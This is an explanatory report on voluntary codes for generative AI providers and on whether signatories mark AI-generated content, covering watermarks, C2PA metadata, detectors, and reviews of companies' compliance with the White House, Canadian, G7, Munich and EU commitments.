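# Voluntary codes for generative AI providers and whether signatories adopt shared content marking

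## What are voluntary AI codes, and what does it mean to mark AI content?

A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that a company may choose to sign. Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have offered such codes to companies that build generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The codes often include a commitment to mark what this software generates so that people or other software can later recognise it as AI-generated.

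People are bad at recognising AI content unaided. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in their research review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, note that observers can score close to chance when telling computer-generated faces from real ones, and sometimes find the fake faces more trustworthy. Companies also have a reason not to mark AI content, since they may expect marks to put customers off, according to *AI Watermarking* by Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026). The paper cites reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided in 2024 not to watermark the chatbot's text, partly because it feared people would use ChatGPT less. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would mark ChatGPT's text in the European Union, and it gives EU law as a reason.

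### Codes with and without a law behind them

Some voluntary codes are not backed by a legal duty to mark AI content. During the Biden administration, for example, Google, OpenAI and other AI firms committed to developing systems to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated," according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). A company that neglects such a commitment mostly risks its reputation.

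The EU's code of June 2026 works differently, because it is tied to a law. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated, whether or not they sign the code. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market before August. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, refusing to sign is not itself a breach, but a company that refuses has to show by other means that it complies. It may have to compare its own measures with those in the code, and it may face more requests for information from the authorities. Fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch,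 van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025).

Signing the EU code is therefore closer to choosing a way to comply with the law than to making a purely voluntary promise. However, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. Signatories can also withdraw. The legal backing makes the code's effect harder to judge, since a company that signs and then starts marking content might have done so anyway because of the law.

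The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops a generative AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper that publishes a generated illustration. One company can be both. Someone who makes AI pictures for fun is neither, and has no duties under these rules.

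Providers have to add marks, which are any machine-readable signs that AI made or altered the content. Deployers have to add labels, which are notices that people can see or hear, to deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and to some text on matters of public interest. A mark can be invisible to viewers, and content can have a mark or a label without the other.

### One picture, from the generator to the feed

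Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded high street, saves the file and posts it on a social network.

Providers add the marks when they generate the content. Images from ChatGPT carry two, according to OpenAI's help page. One is signed metadata, which is information about the file's origin, attached with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. OpenAI uses Content Credentials, which are records that follow the main open standard for signed metadata, published by an industry coalition called C2PA. Each record shows which tool produced the file, when, and which company vouches for the information. The record is stored in the same file as the picture but is not part of the picture.

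The other mark is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content that a matching detector can find. The pattern is in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording, or the choice of words in a text. OpenAI uses SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. A watermark holds much less information than a metadata record, but anyone who copies the picture also copies the watermark.

That advantage matters once people copy or share the picture. If someone takes a screenshot of the flood, the new file has the pixels but none of the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that resizing a picture or changing its format can also remove the metadata. Social networks routinely strip it from uploads, too, to save bandwidth and protect privacy. In October 2025 The Washington Post took a video from Sora, a video generator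 that OpenAI has since discontinued, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight large platforms, all of which removed the credentials.

The watermark has better odds of reaching the feed. It can survive a screenshot or a modest crop, though heavy cropping or compression may make it undetectable. Jia and colleagues turn this kind of survival into a number, which they call durability:

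D = the probability that a verifier can still read the mark after a transformation T, given that the verifier could read it before.

T stands for what happens to the file on its way, drawn at random from the changes likely on a particular route. A durability of 0.9 means that the mark should remain readable after 90% of those changes. Durability depends on the route as well as the mark. Signed metadata might have a durability near 1 when a photographer emails an original file to an editor, and near 0 on a platform that strips metadata from every upload. A laboratory score against a fixed list of distortions is therefore only a rough guide to whether the mark on the flood picture will stay readable.

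After a picture is uploaded, the platform can read its mark and show a label. For that to work, the mark has to survive, the platform has to look for that type of mark, and it has to display the result where people will notice. In the Post's test, only YouTube displayed anything, and it put the notice in the video's description, where viewers had to click to find it. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, covered five platforms that had all promised to label AI-generated images and videos. A reporter posted more than 200 of them across the platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best and labelled 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

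Bontcheva and colleagues state in the EU code that disclosure is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. Viewers would learn from a label on the flood picture that AI generated it, but not whether the street had flooded. A genuine photograph of another town's flood, posted with a false caption, would get no AI label.

### What a detector can and can't establish

A viewer who sees no label can still check the content with a detector, a tool that looks for a particular mark and reports whether it is present. A watermark is invisible without the matching detector, so the viewer has to know or guess which company's tool to try. OpenAI's public checker looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products. Google opened a standalone public detector for SynthID on 7 October 2026. It covers content from Google's AI and from the tools of its industry partners, as Kohli (2026)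 explains in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, puts the number of companies covered at four.

A detector may also find one mark but not another. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, which is developer documentation, includes a sample result for a single image in which the signed metadata is present and valid but the check for SynthID finds nothing. A screenshot would probably lack the metadata but keep the SynthID watermark. A report that a tool "found no mark" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which marks the tool looked for.

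If the checker finds a mark on the flood picture, an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. OpenAI acknowledges that the result does not show how much of the picture the tool generated, who asked for it or why, or whether the person had uploaded a real photograph and asked for a small edit. Someone could also try to copy a mark onto a real photograph to discredit it. Signatories of the EU code have to assess how well their marks resist both copying and removal.

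Then there are plain errors. A false positive is a detector's report that a mark is present when it is not. How much damage false positives do depends on how common marked content is in the pile that someone is checking, and here OpenAI's figures for its text watermark are useful. With the detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish, the best result among the EU's 24 official languages, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. (OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for the weaker languages.)

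If 100 of 1,000 Spanish texts carry the watermark, the detector will flag about 69 of those 100 and about 9 of the other 900, so roughly one flag in nine is wrong. If only 10 carry it, the same detector will flag about 7 of them and about 10 of the rest, so most of its flags are wrong. An error rate that is low enough for choosing which texts to check further may be far too high for accusing anybody.

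A missing mark doesn't prove that a file was made without AI. Uploading might have removed the flood picture's metadata, and compression might have destroyed its watermark. The picture might instead date from before the company began marking, or come from a product its marks don't cover or another company's generator that adds none. For this reason, OpenAI's checker gives no firm result when it finds no mark, and Google's detector can't certify that a human made a file.

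### Five things that "implements" can mean

Terms in this field are used loosely, which can obscure what a company has promised. Fábrega and colleagues collected 49 laws, bills and policy documents, mostly from the United States, and found that "watermarking" sometimes means only invisible patterns, sometimes includes metadata, and sometimes covers every method of tracing content. A company that promises "watermarking" in the widest sense could keep that promise by adding only metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

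The word "implements" is even more ambiguous. Saying that a company implements a code on marking can mean any of five claims, and the evidence about the codes can be grouped by which claim it tests.

1. The company signed. A list of signatories settles this. The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 names for Section 1 of the EU code, the part on marking and detection. By signing, organisations "signal their intention to adhere", as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* puts it. Firms that sell marking and detection tools may sign as well, so a name on the list doesn't even establish that the organisation generates content.

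2. The company says that it marks. Help pages and announcements are the evidence for this claim, and the exceptions in them deserve attention. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU by default, for instance, but business customers who reach its models through the API, its interface for software developers, have to switch text watermarking on themselves.

3. The company's files carry marks. To test this, somebody has to generate content and inspect the files, and the answer can depend on the mark they look for. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service. But Meta AI does signal AI origin in another metadata field, as IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains. (IPTC is the news industry's standards body, and the field is its own.) An inspector who checked for Content Credentials alone would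 count such a file as unmarked.

4. Outsiders can detect the marks. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it put invisible markers in Sora's videos and could find them "with high accuracy", but it kept the detector for internal use. The third claim could have been entirely true at that point, and nobody outside the company could have confirmed it. OpenAI has since opened a public checker for images, audio and PDFs. For its text detector, research and academic institutions have to apply for access.

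5. The marks are compatible with other companies' marks. This means that one tool can read them all, or that a common route leads from a file to the right detector. IPTC gives an example of failure: Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some Meta AI images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Section 1 signatories of the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to put a solution in place for their watermark detectors.

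Tests of social media feeds don't fit neatly under any one of these, since a label may be missing because the generator added no mark or because the platform ignored or deleted it. A company also doesn't have to start at the top of the list. Amazon, for example, is not among the 103 names on the Commission's list, but according to Fábrega and colleagues, it had both an invisible watermark and a publicly available detector by September 2025.

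## What did the codes of 2023 and 2024 promise about marking AI content?

Between July 2023 and February 2024, governments and companies produced four voluntary codes that deal with marking: the White House commitments, Canada's code of conduct, the G7's code of conduct, and an accord on elections that technology companies announced in Munich. None was legally binding, so how far anyone can hold a company to its promise depends on the exact wording, which is often loose.

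### The White House commitments

In *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, a commentary from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Baldridge and Sandhu write that the Biden administration drafted its voluntary commitments mainly with leading American AI companies. The administration also consulted 20 other governments. Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

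There are eight commitments, and the fifth is about marking. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agree to:

- develop "robust mechanisms" for audio and visual content from their publicly available systems, which can be watermarks, records of where the content came from, or both
- develop tools that determine whether a particular piece of content came from their own system
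- work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate towards developing a technical framework" that helps people tell AI-generated audio and visual content from content made by users.

The mark should identify the service or model that created the content, but it doesn't have to identify the user.

When the White House announced the commitments, it spoke broadly of helping users know when content is AI-generated, but the detailed version covers only audio and visual content, not text. Ee and O'Brien noted this gap soon after the announcement in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, and warned that disinformation campaigns could still use unmarked AI text. They could not tell whether text was left out because it is technically difficult to watermark or for political reasons. The commitment also exempts audiovisual content that people can readily distinguish from reality,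 presumably including most cartoons, and content meant to be recognisable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice.

A bigger limit was that the July 2023 commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning better than anything already released. Their examples of models at that frontier included GPT-4 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The promise therefore covered none of the image generators that people were using at the time, and a company could have released a new one no better than DALL-E 2 without having to mark its output. In August 2023, Senator Mark Warner objected in letters to the companies that people could misuse less capable models too.

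The scope changed when the second group of companies signed. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This is stricter for a company that trails its rivals, because its next flagship model is covered even if competitors already have better ones. Models already on the market are exempt, as are smaller models that a company releases later. It is unclear from the September text whether the new scope also applied to the first seven signatories.

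There is also no deadline. The promise covers only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so the longer a company takes to build a watermark, the fewer of its products are covered.

The commitment on detection tools also doesn't require companies to let the public use them. An internal detector, like OpenAI's original one for Sora, would arguably have satisfied the commitment.

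Companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments outlived the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded. But nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies were keeping them. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for giving the same list to companies with very different businesses. A signatory that doesn't generate pictures or sound, for example, has little to do to keep a promise to mark them.

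### Canada's code and the law that never followed

Canada consulted more widely before it published its code. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, held seven roundtables in August and September 2023 and received 24 written submissions. In total, 92 organisations and individuals gave feedback, according to ISED's *What We Heard*. Some doubted that firms would stick to a voluntary code. Others wanted the code to cover only frontier systems, as the American commitments did, or to leave out systems that organisations use internally.

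In its August draft, *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), the Government of Canada asked both developers and deployers to provide a "reliable and freely available method" for detecting their systems' content, such as watermarking. The final code from ISED (2023), which the government launched on 27 September, keeps the free detection method but adds "a near-term focus on audio-visual content" and limits the measure to developers of systems available for public use. Baldridge and Sandhu list the measure among those the government preserved from the draft, but these changes make it narrower.

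Canada's measure is still broader than the White House commitment in some ways. It covers any advanced general-purpose generative system open to the public, including those already on the market. It also covers text, though as a lower priority. The detection method has to be free to use, so a company can't keep its only detector private.

The code doesn't require developers to mark content, because it mentions watermarking only as an example of a detection method. A developer could instead keep its promise by offering a reliable enough classifier, which is software that guesses from the content's features whether AI made it.

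#### Who signed

ISED's list had 46 signatories in June 2026, up from "more than 30" in ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a November briefing for the minister. The list includes a bank (CIBC), payment companies such as Mastercard and Interac, a telecoms group (TELUS), the research institutes Mila, Amii and Vector, and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers.

Probably only a handful of the 46 signatories make image, audio or video generators. Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, appears to be the only one whose main business is generating such content. Cohere develops its own models but is known for text. Large software firms on the list, such as Salesforce and IBM, may include image or voice generation in wider products. The detection measure requires nothing of most signatories, because they haven't developed a generator for public use.

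Most of the companies that the government had in mind did not sign. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* names ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of systems that should follow the code, but none of their makers (OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta) is on the list of signatories. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation but aren't on the list either. Growth in the number of signatories is therefore poor evidence that more AI content in Canada carries a mark.

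#### The case for an interim code

Baldridge and Sandhu credit the government with consulting a wide range of people, but they argue that the final code falls short on much more than marking. It dropped specific requirements for human oversight and for meaningful explanations of how systems work. It has no standards for data quality, so signatories can interpret that measure differently, and it leaves testing and auditing largely to the companies.

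The code does nothing to educate users, which Baldridge and Sandhu call in many ways its most important gap. Of the criticisms of the code, this one matters most for marking, because a free detector is of little use to people who have never heard of it or who misread its results.

The government defended the code as a temporary measure. *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (Government of Canada, 2023) called it a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which was then before Parliament as part of Bill C-27. Firms could follow the code immediately, and ISED expected later regulations under AIDA to address similar issues. This argument was reasonable at the time. The government launched the code about two months after opening the consultation, whereas AIDA had already been before Parliament for more than a year. Baldridge and Sandhu also expected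 AIDA to become law in early 2024.

Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Canada still had no binding federal AI law in June 2026 (Nachez, 2026, *AI for Everyone*). The interim code has been in place for more than three years.

The Canadian government has also started to describe its code more modestly. In the 2023 text, signatories "commit to adopting the identified measures". ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), a discussion paper for a new consultation, calls the detection measure "a recommendation" to developers. It also confirms that Canada doesn't require developers or deployers of generative AI to disclose AI-generated content.

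The Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026 as Bill C-34, would fill only part of the gap. It would make regulated social media services label synthetic content that people are likely to mistake for a real recording, but it would place no duty on the companies whose systems generate the content. A platform could therefore have to label a fake video that has no mark to help identify it. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, argues that the labelling duty doesn't fully solve the problem of identifying misleading synthetic content. A House of Commons committee has called for standardised, visible labels on AI content across all relevant sectors, according to Narcity's *AI content should be labelled* (2026).

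### The G7 code

The G7 countries and the EU began work on their code in May 2023, in talks known as the Hiroshima process, and their leaders welcomed the finished text on 30 October. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems.

The code has no signing procedure. The governments "call on organizations" to follow the actions, and organisations "may endorse" them. Some companies did so publicly. Inflection, for example, welcomed the code on the day of its release and said that it built on the White House commitments. But the code came without an official list of signatories, so it is unclear whether a given company signed up.

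Parts of Action 7, which is about marking, closely follow the White House text. Both provide that a mark should identify the service or model but need not include user information. Action 7 is broader in one respect, since it refers to AI-generated content in general and doesn't exclude text.

The obligations are weaker, though. Organisations should develop and deploy ways to trace content "where technically feasible", and should "endeavor to develop tools or APIs" that let users check whether content came from a particular system. The feasibility condition gives companies an easy reason to leave text unmarked. ISED's 2026 discussion paper still calls text watermarks "brittle and easy to remove", although OpenAI now uses one for ChatGPT in the EU.

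The code also postponed monitoring. The G7 governments promised to develop proposals, in consultation with the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and others, for tools to help hold organisations to the code's actions. An organisation that endorsed the code in October 2023 did not have to report whether it was marking its content.

### The Munich accord

Technology companies announced the fourth code on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. More than 40 countries were due to hold elections that year, and the companies wanted to show that they would act against deceptive AI content about candidates and voting. News reports at the launch counted 20 signatories. More companies joined later, and the conference's page on the code, which dates from after February 2025, names 27, including OpenAI, Google, Meta,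 Stability AI, the voice generator ElevenLabs, TikTok and X.

The marking clause in *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) applies to realistic audio, video and images that users generate with the models in scope, even if the content has nothing to do with politics. The scope includes publicly accessible services and openly released models, but excludes models intended for research or mainly for business customers. The exclusion for business models could matter a great deal, because the public may see images from a generator sold only to businesses.

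The promise is weak. Signatories commit to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate", so a company that had marked nothing by the end of 2024 could say it was still working toward it. The steps in the accord run only "through 2024", which is when the promises end, not a deadline for having marks in place.

The accord is more specific about technology than the earlier codes. It names C2PA's standard for signed metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, but only as examples of methods that companies could help develop, so a signatory can use either, both or something else.

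It is also the only one of the four that covers what happens to marks after people upload content. Social platforms that signed it promise to try to detect deceptive election content. This detection "might include" reading the identifiers that AI companies attach using open standards, but a platform can also keep the promise in other ways, such as asking users to disclose their use of AI.

### How close the codes come to shared marks

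| | White House | Canada | G7 | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafted it** | US administration, mainly with AI companies | Canadian government, after a consultation | G7 governments and the EU | Technology companies |
| **Content covered** | Audio and visual | All types, with audio-visual first | All types, where feasible | Realistic audio, video and images |
| **Detector promised?** | Yes, but not necessarily a public one | Yes, and free to use | Companies should try to develop one | No, though platforms seek to detect deceptive election content |
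| **Common standard promised?** | No, only work with peers towards a framework | No, only a general promise to contribute to standards | No, only encouragement to develop one | No, but C2PA and SynthID appear as examples |
| **Deadline for marks** | None | None | None | None (the accord's steps run through 2024) |
| **Reporting duty** | On models' capabilities and limits, not on marking | On systems' capabilities and limits, not on marking | On systems' capabilities and limits, with monitoring left for later | General openness about how companies handle deceptive election content |

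No company promised in any of these codes to use the same mark as its competitors or to build a detector that reads their marks. The White House pledge to "work with industry peers" is a promise to cooperate. If five companies joined a standards group and each then released its own watermark and detector, all five could have kept the pledge, but someone checking a suspicious picture would still have to try five tools.

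The G7 code comes closest to asking for compatible marks. Action 10 encourages organisations to help develop "interoperable international technical standards" for telling AI-generated content from other content, but it asks them to adopt standards only "where appropriate" and doesn't name a standard or specify who should write one. Sharing tools and "technical signals" about deceptive election content could help one company recognise another's output, but signatories to the Munich accord promise only to explore ways to do this.

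There was some reason for this caution. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, and in 2023 it was unclear which marks would work best. A code that required one watermark might have committed the whole industry to a poor one. But the codes could have specified other details, such as which products needed marks, by what date, and who could use the detector. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. The EU's 2026 code goes further in this direction and sets a date for making watermark detectors work together.

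Differences between the lists of signatories were another obstacle to a shared system. All seven of the first White House signatories also joined the Munich accord, so a core of large American developers made similar promises twice. The lists overlap much less beyond that core. IBM is the only company that signed the White House, Canadian and Munich texts, and Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, signed none of them. Wang and colleagues argue that measures which depend on coordinated action are less likely to succeed when they are voluntary. Compatible marks need more coordination than most measures, because a common detector can't recognise the output of a company that stays out.

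## Did the companies that signed the early codes keep their promises?

By early 2025, most of the big AI developers that had signed the White House commitments or the Munich accord could show some marking of their content. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on eight commitments, and the companies' average was highest on marking, at 92.2%.

Results for the Munich accord were more mixed. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews all 27 signatories. Of the 24 to which the pledge on marking applied, 11 met it by their own account. (The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute in New York.)

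Both reviews rely on what companies wrote about themselves. Neither team generated pictures or recordings to check them for marks, or tested whether one company's tools could read another's marks.

### How the White House signatories were scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored every company on each one. A company earned a point if its published documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were too vague or the researchers found none.

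Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside tests. They argue that this made the comparison fairer, because companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish.

Wang and colleagues read blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them then independently scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

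Four of the indicators cover the commitment on marking: marks on audio, marks on visual content, tools that recognise the company's own content, and work with other companies and standards bodies on a technical framework.

Across all 30 indicators, the average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%.

### Where the 92.2% comes from

Half of the companies automatically scored 100% for content marking because their flagship models didn't generate audio or images. These were Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Their scores raise the average without measuring whether companies mark content, though it would be unfair to say that these eight broke a promise about audio and visual content.

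Wang and colleagues awarded 59 of the 64 points available across the four indicators and 16 companies. Of the points awarded, 33 were automatic, with 32 going to the eight companies above and one to Amazon, whose Nova models made pictures and video but no audio. Companies earned 26 of the other 31 available points, or 83.9%, which is the average Wang and colleagues give for the eight companies that do make audio or image models. This is still the best result for any commitment.

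The evidence behind those points varied a lot:

| Company | Audio | Images and video | Tool for finding its own content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adobe** | Web app that lets creators sign their audio files | Content Credentials, including on images from its Firefly generator | Checker for Content Credentials | 100% |
| **Amazon** | Passed by default | Watermark on everything Nova generates | Watermark checker for its older Titan images, with an update for Nova on the way | 100% |
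| **Apple** | No evidence | Plan to label images in their metadata, but no evidence that it had started | No evidence | 0% |
| **Google** | SynthID | SynthID | SynthID | 100% |
| **Meta** | AudioSeal, a watermarking technique for speech | Visible notices on realistic images | Statement that it was building tools | 100% |
| **Microsoft** | Watermark on speech from one voice feature | Metadata | Checker for Content Credentials | 100% |
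| **OpenAI** | Watermark | Watermark | Tool that estimates whether DALL-E 3 made an image | 100% |
| **Stability AI** | No evidence | Content Credentials on images from its API | Content Credentials again | 75% |

All of these companies except Apple also got the point for working with others.

Some of the points look generous. Adobe's web app lets people sign their own audio, which is different from marking AI-generated audio. Meta got its point for images for visible notices, which are labels rather than marks, although it also described invisible watermarks and metadata elsewhere. Microsoft's voice watermark covered only one feature, so a company could earn the point without marking all its audio.

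The researchers also gave default passes inconsistently. Nvidia got one because its flagship model at the time, Nemotron-4, produced text. The flagship models of OpenAI and Microsoft (o1 and Phi-4) also produced text, but the researchers judged those two companies on their other products. They would not have assessed any image or audio generators that Nvidia offered alongside Nemotron-4.

Apple scored 0%, but it had signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. The score means that the researchers found no published evidence of marking, which Apple had never promised to publish. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to disclose what they were doing.

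Giving companies full credit when they have no content to mark would distort a score for Canada's code even more. Very few of its signatories seem to make image, audio or video generators, so nearly all of them could get full credit by default.

### Why full marks don't mean compatible marks

A company could earn all four points with a system that no other company's software could read. The indicators for audio and visual content accept any kind of watermark or record of origin. The indicator for detection tools requires only that a company be able to recognise its own content.

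Google and Amazon both scored 100%, Google with SynthID and Amazon with its own watermark for Nova. Someone checking a suspicious picture would have needed Google's detector to find SynthID and Amazon's to find the Nova watermark, but this would not have lowered either company's score.

Adobe, Microsoft and Stability AI earned their points for images by using metadata. Adobe and Stability AI used Content Credentials, which any software that supports the C2PA standard can read. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models sat on C2PA's steering committee. But the scores don't distinguish these companies from companies that use marks only they can read.

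The indicator for working with others comes closest to measuring compatibility, but companies earn the point for taking part in joint work rather than for adopting a shared mark. Google got it for contributing to good practices for synthetic media at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Meta also got the point for work with the Partnership, and it joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024. But the publication Indicator later found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to content from meta.ai.

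### What the Munich signatories reported

The Brennan Center, which published its review in February 2025, looked at three opportunities that signatories had to report progress:

- a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, asking how they were carrying out the accord
- an invitation to post an update on the accord's website in September 2024
- a request from the Brennan Center itself in December 2024, which 12 companies answered.

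The companies promised in the accord to be transparent with the public. About 85% of them gave Warner some information, but only six responded on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

For the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers assumed good faith and accepted companies' statements as true. They rated a commitment as met if a company described specific actions covering all of it, partially met if the account was vague or incomplete, and not met if the company provided no information. Each company's final rating is its best from the three occasions, so one detailed letter could be enough for a rating of met.

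Marking falls under the first of the accord's eight commitments, which also covers other ways to identify AI content and research into better ones. The final ratings in the Brennan Center tables break down as follows:

- **Met (11):** Adobe, Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and Truepic
- **Partially met (8):** Anthropic, IBM, Inflection, LG AI Research, Nota, Snap, Stability AI and TrueMedia
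- **Not met, or no information (5):** GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, X and Zefr
- **Not applicable (3):** Gen, McAfee and Trend Micro.

A rating of "met" doesn't always mean that a company marks AI content. Arm, which designs computer processors, earned the rating largely for helping to found and develop C2PA. LinkedIn earned it by labelling posts whose metadata shows that AI made them. Truepic sells technology that other companies use to sign their files.

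The companies in this group that generate content reported using different methods. Google used SynthID. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to images and had built an audio watermark into its voice model. ElevenLabs had a classifier that recognised speech from its own generator, and by December it also reported putting identifiers in metadata. Amazon improved its rating over the year. It told Warner that it was still working to implement C2PA's standard, and later told the Brennan Center that it was adding both metadata based on that standard and an invisible watermark to images from Nova Canvas.

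Several companies with partial ratings left gaps that could matter to someone trying to identify an AI-generated picture. Snap put a visible watermark on images but added no metadata, and LG wrote a notice on the image itself. Stability AI attached Content Credentials to images made through its API, but did not report marking images made with downloaded copies of its models. Inflection was still researching methods.

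#### The companies that didn't report

NetApp and Zefr submitted nothing on any of the three occasions, although Warner's office never contacted Zefr. X and Intuit replied to Warner but did not address the commitment that includes marking. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, replied on its behalf, but the Brennan Center counted only passages that mentioned GitHub by name, and none of them addressed this commitment.

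A "not met" rating is weak evidence that a company did nothing. Across all eight commitments and all three occasions, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. The rest went to companies whose reports left out the commitment in question.

The Brennan Center mainly criticizes the accord for letting companies gain goodwill by signing without having to show what they did afterwards. Even when a company reported a lot of progress, outsiders often could not verify it. The accord gave independent groups no right to audit companies' claims, and it set no common measures of progress, so reports differed widely in what they covered.

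The G7 code has since gained a more structured reporting process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, which includes questions about how they help people identify AI-generated content. Asking every company the same questions makes it easier to compare them and to notice when one avoids a topic. But the answers are self-reported, like the letters to Warner.

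### A check that includes companies outside the codes

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compiled evidence on watermarking at eight AI companies. It also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which an independent expert panel evaluates the safety practices of eight large AI companies (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025).

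The comparison is useful because it covers text and isn't limited to companies that signed a particular code. The Institute found a text watermark at Google, but none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. OpenAI had developed one but was holding it back, partly because it worried about tampering and about stigmatising non-native English speakers. None of this broke the White House commitments, which didn't cover text.

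The Institute found that Google marked images with SynthID, while Meta used watermarks, metadata and visible labels. OpenAI used C2PA metadata but no watermark. Anthropic's models didn't generate images, and the Institute found no marks on images from xAI.

The Institute gave all three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, a "yes" because a Chinese national standard requires them to identify AI content. The companies may well comply, but the requirement isn't evidence that they do. The parts of the standard that the Institute describes are also mostly about labels, such as how large a notice must be, rather than marks.

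Parts of this comparison soon went out of date. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models as the EU's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. By September, *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) described Anthropic's text watermark as the most recent and most public to be deployed. The entries for OpenAI are also out of date, because it now watermarks images and, in the EU, text.

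### How much weight company documents can bear

Published documents are good evidence of what a company says it does, and outsiders can test specific claims. If Amazon says that every image from Nova has a watermark, for example, a researcher can generate some images and run them through Amazon's detector. A statement that a company "supports" watermarking is much harder to check.

Documents can also expose broken promises, but only when a company admits to them or says something that contradicts its commitments. It is harder to tell whether a company kept its promise when it says nothing. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI systems that can carry out tasks for users, found only three agents that support watermarks for the media they generate, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. But 43% of the index's safety-related fields for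 chat agents are blank, so some of the other agents might mark their content without their developers having said so.

Results also depend heavily on the scoring rules. Anthropic's record on marking looks excellent, middling or poor depending on the reviewer, even though all the reviews covered a period when it had no image generator and no known text watermark. Wang and colleagues gave it 100% because it had no audio or images to mark. The Brennan Center rated it "partially met" because Anthropic had described systems for detecting misuse but no tools for identifying where content came from. The Future of Life Institute looked for text watermarks and found none.

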